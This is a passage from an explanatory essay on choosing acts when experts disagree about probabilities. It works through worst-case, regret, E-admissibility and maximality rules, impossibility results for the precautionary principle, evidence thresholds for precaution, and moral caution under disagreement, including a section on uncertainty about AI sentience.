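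The agreement depends on how good the study is. If it detects only half of all dangerous products, it is worth the cost only to people who put the probability of danger between 2% and 15%. The second expert would reject it, because even a favourable result would not persuade him to release the product. If no useful study can finish before the deadline, the company, like the patient at eleven o'clock, has two probabilities that lead to opposite decisions.

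## Which rules pick an act when no probability is agreed?

Suppose an official has to decide about the company's product today, before any useful study can finish. She can let the company sell the product to anyone (Proceed), let it sell only to licensed users (Restrict), or keep the product off the market (Halt). Proceed is worth 10 if the product is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. Restrict is worth 6 if it is safe and −20 if it is dangerous, and Halt is worth 0 either way. One expert puts the probability of danger at 1% and the other puts it at 30%. The official has no good reason to trust one more than the other, so she keeps both numbers as a set of probabilities.

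If *p* is the probability of danger, Proceed has an expected value of 10 − 110*p* and Restrict has one of 6 − 26*p*.

| Act | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 8.9 | −23 |
| Restrict | 5.74 | −1.8 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

The first expert would choose Proceed and the second would choose Halt. Both put Restrict second.

### Four rules

The official could judge each act by the lowest expected value that either expert gives it. If *E*(*a* | *P*) is the expected value of act *a* under the probabilities *P*, she works out

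worst(*a*) = the minimum of *E*(*a* | *P*) over every *P* in the set

and chooses the act whose worst value is highest. The worst values are −23 for Proceed, −1.8 for Restrict and 0 for Halt, so she chooses Halt.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, proves that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if she had a set of probabilities and followed this worst-case rule. One condition is uncertainty aversion: someone who is indifferent between two acts never thinks a random mixture of them worse than either. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on red might have no chance of winning, and so might a bet on black. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, her chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so she may prefer the coin toss to either bet. The theorem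 derives the set of probabilities from the person's own choices. It doesn't show that an official ought to fill her set with the opinions of experts, or that she ought to be averse to uncertainty.

Another approach is to limit how far she might fall short of the best available act. The regret of an act under *P* is the difference between the highest expected value on offer and its own:

regret(*a* | *P*) = the maximum of *E*(*b* | *P*) over every act *b*, minus *E*(*a* | *P*)

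She chooses the act whose greatest regret is smallest. If the first expert is right, Restrict falls short of the best act by 3.16 and Halt by 8.9. If the second is right, Proceed falls short by 23 and Restrict by 1.8. Restrict's greatest regret is therefore 3.16, compared with 23 for Proceed and 8.9 for Halt, so she chooses Restrict.

The remaining two rules only tell her which acts she may choose. The philosopher Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, calls an act *E-admissible* if it has the greatest expected value under at least one probability in the set. The statistician Peter Walley's rule of *maximality* allows an act unless some other single act is better under every probability in the set. The two definitions differ only in the order of their conditions:

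- *a* is E-admissible if there is some *P* under which *a* is at least as good as every other act;
- *a* is maximal if, for every other act, there is some *P* under which *a* is at least as good as that act.

Proceed and Halt are both E-admissible and maximal. Restrict is maximal, because it is better than Halt by the first expert's probability and better than Proceed by the second's. But it is not E-admissible, because neither expert thinks it best.

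Maximality does not require an act to be best under every probability, though some accounts describe it that way. That much stricter rule would leave the official with nothing to choose. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives Walley's definition, which also excludes any act if another does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one.

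Troffaes proves that, once such dominated acts are removed, every E-admissible act is maximal and the worst-case rule always selects a maximal act. But that act may not be E-admissible. In his example, someone chooses among six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Maximality allows four of the bets and E-admissibility allows three. The worst-case rule selects a bet that pays the same on heads and tails, which E-admissibility rules out.

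### May the official compromise?

The experts' probabilities average 15.5%. At that probability, Proceed is worth −7.05, Restrict 1.97 and Halt 0, so averaging selects Restrict, which neither expert would choose. Minimising regret also selects Restrict, but E-admissibility rules it out.

Whether the official should accept that prohibition depends on why she has two numbers. If she believes that one expert is right but doesn't know which, her probability is some weighted average of theirs, and she can't rule out any number between 1% and 30%. Restrict has the greatest expected value whenever *p* is between about 4.8% and 23.1%, which corresponds to giving the second expert a weight between 13% and 76%. So if she allows every probability from 1% to 30%, Restrict becomes E-admissible.

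| Rule | Only 1% and 30% | The whole interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case expected value | Halt | Halt |
| Least maximum regret | Restrict | Restrict |
| E-admissibility | Proceed or Halt | Any of the three |
| Maximality | Any of the three | Any of the three |

The worst-case result stays the same because each expected value rises or falls in a straight line as *p* changes, so its lowest point is at one end of the interval. An act's greatest regret is also at one end. Levi requires the set to be convex, so it must contain every weighted average of its members. His version of the rule therefore lets the official choose any of the three acts.

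The best argument for E-admissibility over maximality also doesn't count against Restrict. Levi imagines someone who is offered two opposite bets on a question she knows nothing about. The first wins $55 if the answer is yes and loses $45 if it is no, and the second does the reverse. She may also decline both. Declining is maximal, because neither bet beats it under every probability. But it is never best, because whatever the probability, one of the bets has an expected value of at least $5. She could also toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, which would give her an expected gain of $5 whichever answer is correct. It would be odd to decline when she could do this, and Troffaes uses a similar lottery to question the cautious choice in his coin example.

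No lottery between Proceed and Halt is as good as Restrict in both experts' opinions. To match Restrict, the lottery would have to give Proceed a chance of at least 65% for the first expert and at most 8% for the second. When the set contains only the two experts' probabilities, E-admissibility therefore forbids a compromise, Restrict, that no other available option or lottery improves on for both experts.

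Maximality has a fault of its own, which Levi shows by changing the stakes of his bets. If each bet wins $45 or loses $55, both have a negative expected value when the two answers are about equally likely, so declining is best at those probabilities. That seems an important difference from the original bets, but all three choices are maximal in both versions. The rule compares acts only in pairs and does not check whether any single probability makes an act better than every rival.

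The sensible course for the official is to use E-admissibility with the whole interval, unless she has a reason to think that only the two endpoints are credible. If she uses the whole interval, she may choose Restrict, as long as she admits that neither expert recommended it.

### How far the answers depend on the numbers

Under the worst-case rule, the official in effect follows the second expert. She chooses Halt whenever his figure is above 23%, whether the first expert says 1% or one in a billion.

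The other methods use both opinions. If the first expert's figure is 1%, the regret rule leads to Restrict when the second expert's is between about 9% and 57%, and averaging does when it is between about 9% and 45%. So if an official doubts that the second expert's 30% is exact, she can be more confident that averaging or the regret rule would still lead to Restrict than that the worst-case rule would still lead to Halt. If the second expert lowered his estimate to 20%, Restrict would have a worst expected value of 0.8, and all three methods would lead to it.

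The regret rule is awkward because an act nobody chooses can affect the result. Suppose the official could also halt sales and pay for a factory to make protective equipment for other countries already using the product. This would lose 10 if the product is safe and gain 50 if it is dangerous, so its expected value is −9.4 for the first expert and 8 for the second. The best act in the second expert's opinion is now worth 8 instead of 0, which raises the greatest regret of Restrict from 3.16 to 9.8. The greatest regret of Halt stays at 8.9 and the factory's is 18.3, so the official switches from Restrict to Halt.

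The patient with appendicitis can avoid most of these difficulties. The operation has the better worst case, with an expected harm of 10 compared with 24 for waiting. It also has the smaller maximum regret, 6 compared with 14, and averaging favoured it too. Because these three methods agree, she doesn't have to decide which is correct. E-admissibility and maximality are less definite. They always give the same answer when there are only two acts, and here they allow either.

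### Acting with the conflict unresolved

But the official may have to act without ever settling which expert was right. Levi defended this possibility at length in *Hard Choices* (1986), and his later paper explains it by contrasting two people who can't give a single probability. The first thinks she is committed to one number but can't work out exactly what it is. The second is clear about her opinion, which is that the evidence doesn't rule out several numbers. Levi calls the first person's probabilities *imprecise* and the second's *indeterminate*.

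Someone whose probabilities are merely imprecise has to choose as if she had settled on one number, and has to use that number in related decisions. This requirement doesn't apply to someone whose probabilities are indeterminate. If she chooses Halt, she has picked an act that is best under one probability she can't exclude, but she hasn't judged it better than Proceed all things considered, because in Levi's view the two acts are not comparable.

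When several acts are E-admissible, Levi lets the official choose among them by a further criterion, such as the best worst-case expected value, though he doesn't require that one. He insists that this isn't pessimism about the facts, because she has already used everything she believes to work out which acts are E-admissible. She can therefore choose Halt for the sake of security without raising her credence in danger to 30%. This fits the earlier distinction between accepting a premise for action and believing it.

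Walley worried about what happens when someone repeatedly chooses the safe option. Suppose someone offers Levi's original bets on separate occasions, each against the alternative of not betting. A person who follows the worst-case rule will decline both and gain nothing. If she had accepted both, she would have won $55 on one and lost $45 on the other, for a certain gain of $10. Levi replies that she should consider the two decisions together if she expects both. That is good advice for an individual, but harder for a government to follow when its departments approve projects separately. Each of two projects can look too risky to the department reviewing it, even though one would do well in exactly the circumstances where the other did badly.

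So far the official has used the same set of probabilities whatever the stakes. The decision theorists Brian Hill and Richard Bradley have developed the idea that higher stakes call for opinions held with more confidence. A person may be fairly confident that a probability lies in a narrow range and almost certain that it lies in a much wider one. On this view, she can rely on the narrow range for small decisions but should use the wide one for large decisions.

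Suppose the official is fairly confident that the probability of danger is between 5% and 15%, but when the stakes are high she is willing to rely only on a wider range, from 1% to 30%. Restrict is the best act at every probability in the narrow range, so all four rules pick it. On the wide range, they do not all pick the same act. If only a small town will use the product, she may rely on the narrow range and choose Restrict. If the whole country will use it, and every gain and loss is a thousand times larger, she should use the wide range, and the worst-case rule then picks Halt. In ordinary expected value theory, multiplying all the values by a thousand never changes which act is best.

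This explains why people reasonably ask for more evidence before building a reactor than before repainting a school. But someone still has to decide how much confidence is required at each level of stakes. The approach also suits one person's opinions better than a dispute between experts. If the first expert is very confident of his 1% and the second is very confident of her 30%, the official has no narrow range that both would accept.

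### Rules that put catastrophe first

All the rules so far treat a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as a loss of 10. Many defenders of precaution think some outcomes are too terrible to weigh against ordinary benefits in this way. They prefer a rule that puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of everything else.

Peterson, whose rules for belief came up earlier, tried to prove in a 2006 paper that no such rule can be a sound guide to action. He looked for a requirement so weak that every defender of the precautionary principle would accept it. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* quotes the result. If one act is more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, one should prefer the other, provided that the two catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Peterson proved that this requirement is inconsistent with three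 further conditions taken together:

- one should never prefer an act to another that does at least as well whatever happens (dominance);
- one can rank all acts from better to worse (total order);
- a worsening of the odds among ordinary outcomes can be exactly offset by some change in the likelihood of a catastrophe (the Archimedean condition).

To illustrate the third condition, suppose an act has four equally likely results, worth 10, 5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the 10 to the 5 lowers the act's expected value by 0.5, and moving ten points from the −10 to the −5 restores it.

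Boyer-Kassem has three objections. The first is that Peterson assumes people can list the possible outcomes, whereas precaution may matter most when they can't. The damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise, as did the link between BSE in cattle and a fatal brain disease in people.

His second objection is to the Archimedean condition. Someone who believes that no ordinary benefit can make up for a catastrophe rejects the idea that changes in the odds of one can offset changes in the odds of the other, so Peterson has shown only that her principle conflicts with a condition she never accepted. Boyer-Kassem adds that people may be unable to compare even ordinary outcomes, such as economic gains in one place and deaths in another.

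The third objection is that Peterson's requirement compares only the *most likely* catastrophe of each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways of repairing it. To put numbers on his case, suppose the first method kills the repair team if any one of five devices explodes. Each has a 4% chance of exploding, and no two can explode together, so the team has a 20% chance of dying. The second method kills the team only if one other device explodes, which has a 10% chance. The first method is twice as dangerous, but Peterson's requirement recommends it because 4% is less than 10%. If the five explosions are described as a single event, the requirement recommends the second method instead, although nothing about the plant has changed.

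### Stewart's two-premise proof

Boyer-Kassem's objections damage the original version of Peterson's theorem. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, rebuilds the argument with much weaker assumptions. He assumes only that people can pick out one or more acceptable acts from any list, not that they can rank all acts or compare the likelihoods of all events. Two acts may both be acceptable because they are equally good, or because nobody can compare them.

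His first theorem has just two premises. The first is a strong precautionary rule with two clauses:

1. if one act is more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, it is not acceptable in a choice between the two;
2. if the two are equally likely to lead to a catastrophe, both are acceptable.

The second premise, *covariance*, is that reducing the chance of a worse outcome improves an act. More exactly, suppose one act is more likely to lead to a worse outcome than to a better one, and a second act is identical except that these two outcomes are swapped. In a choice between the two acts, only the second is acceptable.

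To see the contradiction, suppose the mayor below the cracked dam has two evacuation plans and the dam may fail in either of two ways. Any death toll of 100 or more counts as a catastrophe.

| | Dam holds (90%) | Fails at the base (7%) | Fails at the top (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | Nobody dies | 100 die | 1,000 die |
| Plan Y | Nobody dies | 1,000 die | 100 die |

Both plans have a 10% chance of catastrophe, so both are acceptable by the second clause. But Plan X is Plan Y with the two death tolls swapped, and Plan Y makes the higher toll more likely than the lower one. By covariance, only Plan X is acceptable. Plan Y is therefore both acceptable and unacceptable, which is a contradiction.

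The proof works for any two catastrophes, as long as one is worse than the other. It also doesn't require numerical probabilities, only that one kind of failure is more likely than the other.

A defender of precaution should drop the second clause. Caring about catastrophes doesn't require indifference between 100 deaths and 1,000, and Stewart says in a note that a defender might appeal to other considerations when the likelihoods are equal. The first clause is consistent with covariance. For example, if the probabilities are known, the mayor could first minimise the chance of a catastrophe and then, among the plans that tie, choose the one with the highest expected value. This rule satisfies both requirements and selects Plan X.

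Dropping the second clause answers the theorem, but the first clause is hard to accept by itself. Suppose plan A has a 2% chance of killing 100 people and plan B has a 1.9% chance of killing a million. The first clause rules out plan A because it is slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A rule that gives priority to avoiding catastrophe has to consider how bad each catastrophe would be as well as how likely it is.

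### May a benefit ever justify a greater risk of catastrophe?

Peterson's weaker requirement avoids this problem because it applies only to equally bad catastrophes, and only when the difference in likelihood is large enough. Stewart's second theorem concerns a version of this requirement, which asks only that neither catastrophe is a more acceptable choice than the other. This version covers acts with one catastrophic outcome each, and it counts every state of the world in which that outcome occurs. The leaking plant is not a counterexample to it, because the first repair method has a 20% chance of killing the team however someone divides up the explosions.

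Stewart replaces the Archimedean condition with a much weaker one. He assumes only that there is at least one case where two acts have the same possible outcomes, one outcome is catastrophic, no outcome is negligibly unlikely, and the act with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. The philosopher Daniel Steel had objected that it is arbitrary to say what change in the odds would exactly compensate for another. Stewart's condition answers this objection because it doesn't require exact compensation.

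The theorem is that the precautionary requirement and this condition are inconsistent. Its proof is very short because the two are almost direct opposites. The condition sometimes allows an act with a sufficiently higher chance of the catastrophe in such a choice, which the requirement always forbids.

An example shows how plausible the condition can be. Suppose a patient with a painful chronic illness can have either of two treatments:

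| Treatment | Death | Slight relief | Full cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| B | 3% | 1% | 96% |

Many people would think Treatment B is a reasonable choice. If three times the risk of death counts as "sufficiently more likely", these people reject the precautionary requirement, at least for individual patients.

A defender has two replies. She can hold that only much larger disasters, such as the collapse of a society, count as catastrophes, and that no cure or profit could justify a substantially higher chance of one. This is consistent, and close to Boyer-Kassem's view that the theorem merely sets two opposite convictions side by side. Alternatively, she can hold that whether a risk is "sufficiently" higher depends on what people stand to gain. That also avoids the contradiction, but it makes the requirement nearly empty, because it then forbids only those extra risks too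 large for the benefit.

Stewart has therefore shown that appealing to incomparable values doesn't remove every conflict between the requirement and trade-offs. Someone who can't say whether a life is worth more than a sum of money may still regard a riskier act as acceptable, and one such case is enough for a conflict. But he hasn't shown that she must regard any riskier act as acceptable. He disagrees with Boyer-Kassem more directly about unknown outcomes. He allows the list of outcomes to be vague and provisional, but doubts that anyone can apply the precautionary principle in an interesting way without some idea of what might happen. An official who fears only that "something may go wrong" needs to be more specific before she can compare acts, because that is true of every act.

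### Precaution as the second step

Stewart suggests that the trouble comes from applying trade-offs and precaution at the same time, and he considers a rule that applies them in order. The official first discards every act that is not E-admissible, then chooses from the rest the act with the best worst-case expected value. If she has only one probability, the rule picks the act with the greatest expected value.

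In the product example, the rule picks Halt. The first step leaves Proceed and Halt if it uses only the two experts' probabilities, and all three acts if it uses the whole interval. Halt has the best worst case either way.

The order of the steps matters in Levi's original bets. Under the worst-case rule alone, the person declines both bets. Under the two-step rule she has to take one, even though each has a worst expected value of −$45, because declining is not best under any probability. Levi accepts this result. But if only the first bet were offered, declining would pass the first step and be chosen at the second. Adding the opposite bet can therefore lead her to accept a bet she would otherwise decline. This is merely odd for small sums, but if losing meant the destruction of a city, few people who favour precaution would agree that the extra option had made it wrong to decline.

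Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so that people first avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected value. This suits those people better, but the choice then depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. If only the loss of 100 counts, Restrict and Halt are both certain to avoid catastrophe, and the official still has to choose between them while the two experts disagree. If she used the average of their probabilities, she would choose Restrict. If the loss of 20 counts as well, only Halt passes the first step. That would be true even if both experts put the danger at one in a million, unless she had a further rule for ignoring very small risks.

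## When is precaution justified before experts agree?

An official who wants to give priority to avoiding catastrophe has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how strong the evidence for one must be. Governments have faced both questions since the 1980s, when the precautionary principle began to spread through international environmental agreements. The two most quoted statements of the principle have quite different requirements.

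### Rio and Wingspread

In 1992, governments at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under Principle 15, when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference in 1998 and agreed that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. They put the burden of proof on the people who propose the activity. They also wanted decisions to be made openly and democratically, after looking at every alternative,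 including taking no action.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration rules out only scientific uncertainty as a reason for not taking precautions. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions at all still complies, as long as they don't cite uncertainty to justify it. For example, an official could allow a risky product because a ban would put people out of work. Under the Wingspread Statement, she would have to take precautions once the product posed a threat.

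The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers weak principles like Rio's trivial, because everyone accepts that precautions do not require complete proof. But people have often used the lack of proof to argue against regulation, even when they had some evidence of harm. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel thinks the weak principle also limits which methods officials may use. Suppose a government will not restrict a chemical without a cost-benefit analysis, and the analysis needs probabilities that nobody can supply. Uncertainty then becomes a reason for inaction, even though nobody intended that.

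The Wingspread Statement has the opposite fault, because almost any activity threatens some harm. Turner and Hartzell ask whether it applies to someone using a little weedkiller in a kitchen garden. They also ask who should pay for precautions, and what to do when health and the environment conflict. Genetically modified crops, for example, might feed hungry people but damage ecosystems.

### Threat, knowledge and remedy

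The philosopher Neil Manson found that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts. A damage condition describes the feared harm, a knowledge condition sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy states what they should do about it. The table includes a third version, which Manson calls the catastrophe principle and rejects.

| Version | Harm | State of knowledge | Remedy |
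|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Short of full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautionary measures |
| Catastrophe principle | A catastrophe | The catastrophe is merely possible | Take precautions against it |

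Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precautionary measures: abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm, and arranging in advance to repair it. The mayor of the town below the cracked dam could have the reservoir emptied, pay engineers to reinforce the wall, move the school uphill, or set up a fund, which could rebuild flooded houses but could not help people who drowned.

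How much evidence the mayor needs should depend on which precaution she is considering. In the economist Alan Randall's general form of the precautionary principle, people should use a remedy stronger than *R* if there is evidence stronger than *E* of a threat more serious than *T*. He would accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to help people learn about the threat. The mayor could therefore fit sensors to the dam based on a single worrying photograph, but she would need much more evidence to empty the reservoir.

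### When should the worst case decide?

One strong remedy is to ignore probabilities and choose the option with the best worst outcome. As a general rule, this is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that could be worth 7 or 6 and another that could be worth 15 or 5. The rule selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if each option's higher value had a probability of 99%, the first option would have an expected value of only 6.99, compared with 14.9 for the second.

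In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to choices that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

1. nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes, or the available estimates are extremely insecure;
2. the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
3. the options that the rule rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes;
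4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The official deciding about the company's product can use these conditions to check whether she should halt sales. The first condition holds if neither expert has good grounds for the figures of 1% and 30%. The second may hold if the product is a slightly better frying pan, since she may care little about losing its benefits. It fails if the product is a drug for a fatal disease, because halting sales guarantees only that patients go on dying. She can also restrict the product to licensed users, and the third condition fails if she could tolerate the worst result of doing that, a loss of 20. She would then not need to halt sales completely.

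Gardiner thinks his rule fits both ordinary precautions, such as buying insurance, and climate change. He thinks the controversy over climate change is about whether the rule's conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable.

Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution has only minor drawbacks and is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe, several rules that usually conflict will all favor it, and so will most critics of precaution. Real policies generally involve harder trade-offs, and Gardiner's core case offers little guidance on them. This is a fair criticism of the conditions as a complete theory, but they are still useful for identifying what people disagree about. For example, two officials who disagree about the drug may find that they agree about its dangers and differ only over the second condition.

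Mariam Thalos doubts that any single rule could capture precaution. In *There is no core to precaution* (2009), she describes various precautionary practices in navigation, which suit different stages between meeting a problem and resolving it. She thinks these practices can't be ranked from weak to strong. A captain in fog, for instance, may slow down, post a lookout and prepare the lifeboats. In doing so, the captain isn't choosing the option with the best worst case from a fixed list. Thalos's objection is strongest where people can take many small steps over time. A rule such as Gardiner's may still help an official who has to approve or refuse a product today, because she has fewer steps available.

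### How plausible must a danger be?

Gardiner's fourth condition excludes unrealistic outcomes, and Manson's criticism of the catastrophe principle shows why some limit of this kind is necessary. He compares the principle with Pascal's wager, on which the mere possibility of eternal punishment for unbelief is a reason to believe in God. Critics reply that God might instead punish people who believe only to protect themselves. Similarly, if the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies banning a product, it also counts against the ban, because the ban might prevent research that would have led to a vaccine people will need in a future pandemic. Nobody can show that this is impossible, so the principle gives reasons for and against every course of action.

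A feared outcome must meet a minimum standard of plausibility before anyone takes precautions against it. The philosopher David Resnik proposes that a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it. These might show that it fits with what scientists already know, resembles something that has happened before, or explains the observations well. He distinguishes plausibility from probability because a threat may be scientifically credible but still very unlikely.

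Suppose the mayor receives two warnings. One is an anonymous letter predicting that the dam will collapse on the first of June. The other is from an engineer, who reports that similar cracks preceded a collapse elsewhere, that water pressure could widen them, and that instruments show the wall moving. The engineer has a precedent, a mechanism and an independent measurement, so the collapse is a real possibility even if she can't give a precise probability. She might still put it between 0.1% and 20%, and the mayor would learn much more from that range than from the letter.

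Once a danger has passed the threshold, the more severe it is, the less further evidence people should demand before acting. Carter and Peterson discuss whether the standard of evidence should vary with severity in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*. In a later reply, they compare a reactor that might kill ten people with one that might kill ten billion, and say that weaker evidence would surely justify action against the second. But some minimum of evidence should be required however severe the danger, because otherwise the anonymous letter-writer could get the valley evacuated by predicting a bigger flood.

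Carter and Peterson also see a difficulty in deciding whose view of severity counts. If a road in Alaska threatens a species of salmon, an environmental regulator may regard extinction as a grave loss while the construction company does not. Steglich-Petersen replies in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle* that any rule that weighs costs has to deal with conflicting interests, usually through politics. Carter and Peterson are not satisfied, because a compromise between entrenched interests may hardly change when the actual damage does. This is a real weakness of political bargaining, but people could reduce it by agreeing how serious various harms are before a particular road is proposed.

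Setting the threshold too high would defeat its purpose because, as Turner and Hartzell point out, the more evidence a principle requires, the less it can help when scientists are uncertain. A low threshold is easier to defend if meeting it leads only to cheap measures at first, such as the sensors on the dam.

### What if the estimate itself is doubtful?

Many defenders of precaution also ignore risks below some very small probability. Carter and Peterson, for example, think it would be absurd to take precautions against a one-in-19-billion lifetime risk of cancer from certain food additives. But an official needs to know how reliable such a figure is.

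Multiplying a risk estimate by the chance that it is correct is a mistake, because the less anyone trusts the estimate, the smaller the risk appears. Carter and Peterson consider this calculation for a substance that scientists estimate has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving someone cancer. If there is only a 1% chance that the estimate is correct, multiplying the two numbers gives one in a hundred billion.

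They also consider setting separate thresholds for the probability of a risk and for confidence in that probability. An official might ignore a risk only if it is below one in a billion and she is at least 95% sure of the figure. This also seems wrong, because she would ignore a risk just below one in a billion if she was 95% sure of it, but take precautions against a risk of one in a trillion if she was 94.9% sure.

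Steglich-Petersen proposes calculating the probability that the substance is safe, because the Wingspread Statement requires the substance's proponents to show that it is. Lower confidence in the estimate then lowers the probability of safety, as it should. Carter and Peterson reply that the burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence, not how to combine the probabilities.

They are right about that, and simple multiplication fails in either direction for the same reason. It leaves out what happens if the estimate is wrong. Let *a* be the estimated probability of harm, *q* the chance that the estimate is correct, and *b* the probability of harm if it is not. The overall probability of harm is then

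*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

Multiplying the two numbers for danger gives only *qa*, which amounts to assuming the substance is harmless if the scientists are wrong. Multiplying the numbers for safety amounts to assuming it is certainly harmful if they are wrong. In the example, that gives about a 1% chance of safety, and so a 99% chance of cancer. Both sides accept that a serious method would be more complicated than multiplication, but Carter and Peterson expect any plausible method to face a similar tension. Including *b* removes the tension, as these invented figures show.

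| Estimate of harm | Chance that it is correct | Probability of harm if it is wrong | Overall probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 99% | One in a thousand | About one in 100,000 |
| One in a billion | 1% | One in a thousand | About one in 1,000 |
| 10% | 90% | 0 | 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 0 | 3% |

In the first two rows, the estimate is reassuring, so doubting it raises the expected danger. In the last two, the estimate comes from an alarming study and there is no other reason to fear the substance, so doubting the study lowers the expected danger. Steglich-Petersen gives an example in which doubt alone doesn't determine whether the expected danger rises or falls. He reads a forecast of an 80% chance of thunderstorms, then decides it is equally likely that the forecast was for another city. His overall chance of a storm is above 80% only if *b* is above 80%.

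Experts who disagree about a danger will often disagree about *b* too. If their estimates of *b* range from zero to one in a thousand, the overall probability in the second row could be anywhere from almost zero to about one in a thousand. An official should then find out whether the higher figure would justify a precaution. Reversing the burden of proof may not help with this arithmetic, but it gives companies a reason to do the research. If the law treats a product as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its makers may prefer not to investigate its risks.

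### When experts can't agree whether the threshold is met

Experts sometimes disagree so deeply that an official can't tell whether a danger has passed the threshold. The philosopher McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, finds this problem in deciding how to treat AI systems that might be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. People may cause suffering on a huge scale if they wrongly assume that a system isn't sentient, but treating it as sentient when it isn't will waste resources that could have helped beings who can suffer.

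Jonathan Birch argues for proportionate precautions when the chance of sentience would be "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland objects that nobody can estimate this chance well enough. Some researchers think consciousness depends on biology, while others think a computer could have it. They also disagree about which signs of consciousness to look for, and whether signs that work for animals are evidence of consciousness in a machine. If the threshold for precaution were a 5% chance and reasonable estimates for a system ran from 0.5% to 20%, nobody could say with confidence whether the system met it.

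Another proposal is to avoid building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland sees the same problem with this proposal, because people disagree even about how uncertain everyone should be. Some are confident that current language models are not conscious, while others think the question is open.

Expert disagreement is a good objection to a policy that depends entirely on one threshold, but officials can still choose some precautions without settling the dispute. Suppose mistreating a sentient system would cause a loss of 1,000 units. A precaution that prevents this but causes a loss of 1 unit is worth taking if the chance of sentience is above 0.1%, so it is worthwhile across the whole range of estimates, from 0.5% to 20%. If the precaution causes a loss of 100 units, it is worth taking only above 10%, so the decision depends on which estimates are right.

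McClelland proposes asking whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He thinks scientists can look for such states without solving the problem of consciousness. An AI that lacks them is not sentient and cannot suffer, even if it is conscious. He compares this with colour vision in sharks, which lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart, so we know that they do not experience colour, whether or not they are conscious. McClelland would avoid building AI systems that have such states.

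He admits that the tests would be difficult, since a system may have learned from human writing to respond as if it had feelings. His proposal could also have serious drawbacks if advanced AI turns out to need such states. But the method is useful well beyond AI, because experts who can't agree whether a harm will happen may still agree on something it would require. For example, if engineers can't determine whether a dam will fail, surveyors may still be able to determine whether the water would reach a school.

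### Is disagreement a reason to refrain?

The philosopher Jonathan Matheson argues that people should sometimes refrain from an act simply because they can't rule out that it is seriously wrong. The handout *Peer Disagreement* gives one of his examples. Vlad is about to crush a car at a junkyard when his friend Lola screams that she has just seen her daughter climb into it. Another friend, Marco, says he has been watching and nobody got in. Vlad has no reason to trust one over the other, so he should suspend judgement about whether the girl is in the car. Since he can't rule out that she is, he shouldn't crush it.

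Matheson (2021), in *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, states a general principle for when to refrain from an act. Someone who has considered the act should refrain if she knows that refraining would not be wrong, and if she ought either to believe that the act is a serious moral wrong or to suspend judgement about whether it is.

Matheson applies this to moral controversies, including eating meat. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 48% thought eating animals was permissible and 45% thought it was not. If disagreement on this scale means that a philosopher should suspend judgement, he should not order a burger when he could order falafel, which nobody objects to. Matheson draws similar conclusions about abortion and about failing to give to charity.

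One objection is that people with bad moral views could use the principle to restrict everyone else. In the American South of 1880, many neighbours of an interracial couple would have thought the relationship wrong, but it would be repugnant to conclude that the couple had to separate. Matheson's principle implies this only if the neighbours' opinion gives the couple a good reason to suspend judgement, and opinions that rest on prejudice do not. The couple could also deny that separating would be harmless. But both replies require the couple to trust their own judgement about which disagreements to take seriously, and Elga's example of Ann and Beth showed how easily people can dismiss their opponents this way.

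The clause about refraining matters most for forced choices. Vlad's choice is forced in that he must either crush the car or leave it, but leaving it does no harm. Suppose instead that the car is blocking an ambulance with a dying man inside, and the crusher is the only way to clear the road in time. Vlad no longer knows that refraining is permissible, so Matheson's principle doesn't settle what he should do.

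Disagreement can also remove the knowledge that the principle requires. The patient with appendicitis can't treat waiting as undisputed, because one of her surgeons thinks it would be a dangerous mistake. If his opinion is a good reason to doubt that she may wait, and his colleague's is a good reason to doubt that she should have the operation, the principle supports neither option. It works in the burger case because only one of the two options is disputed.

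### When precautions carry risks of their own

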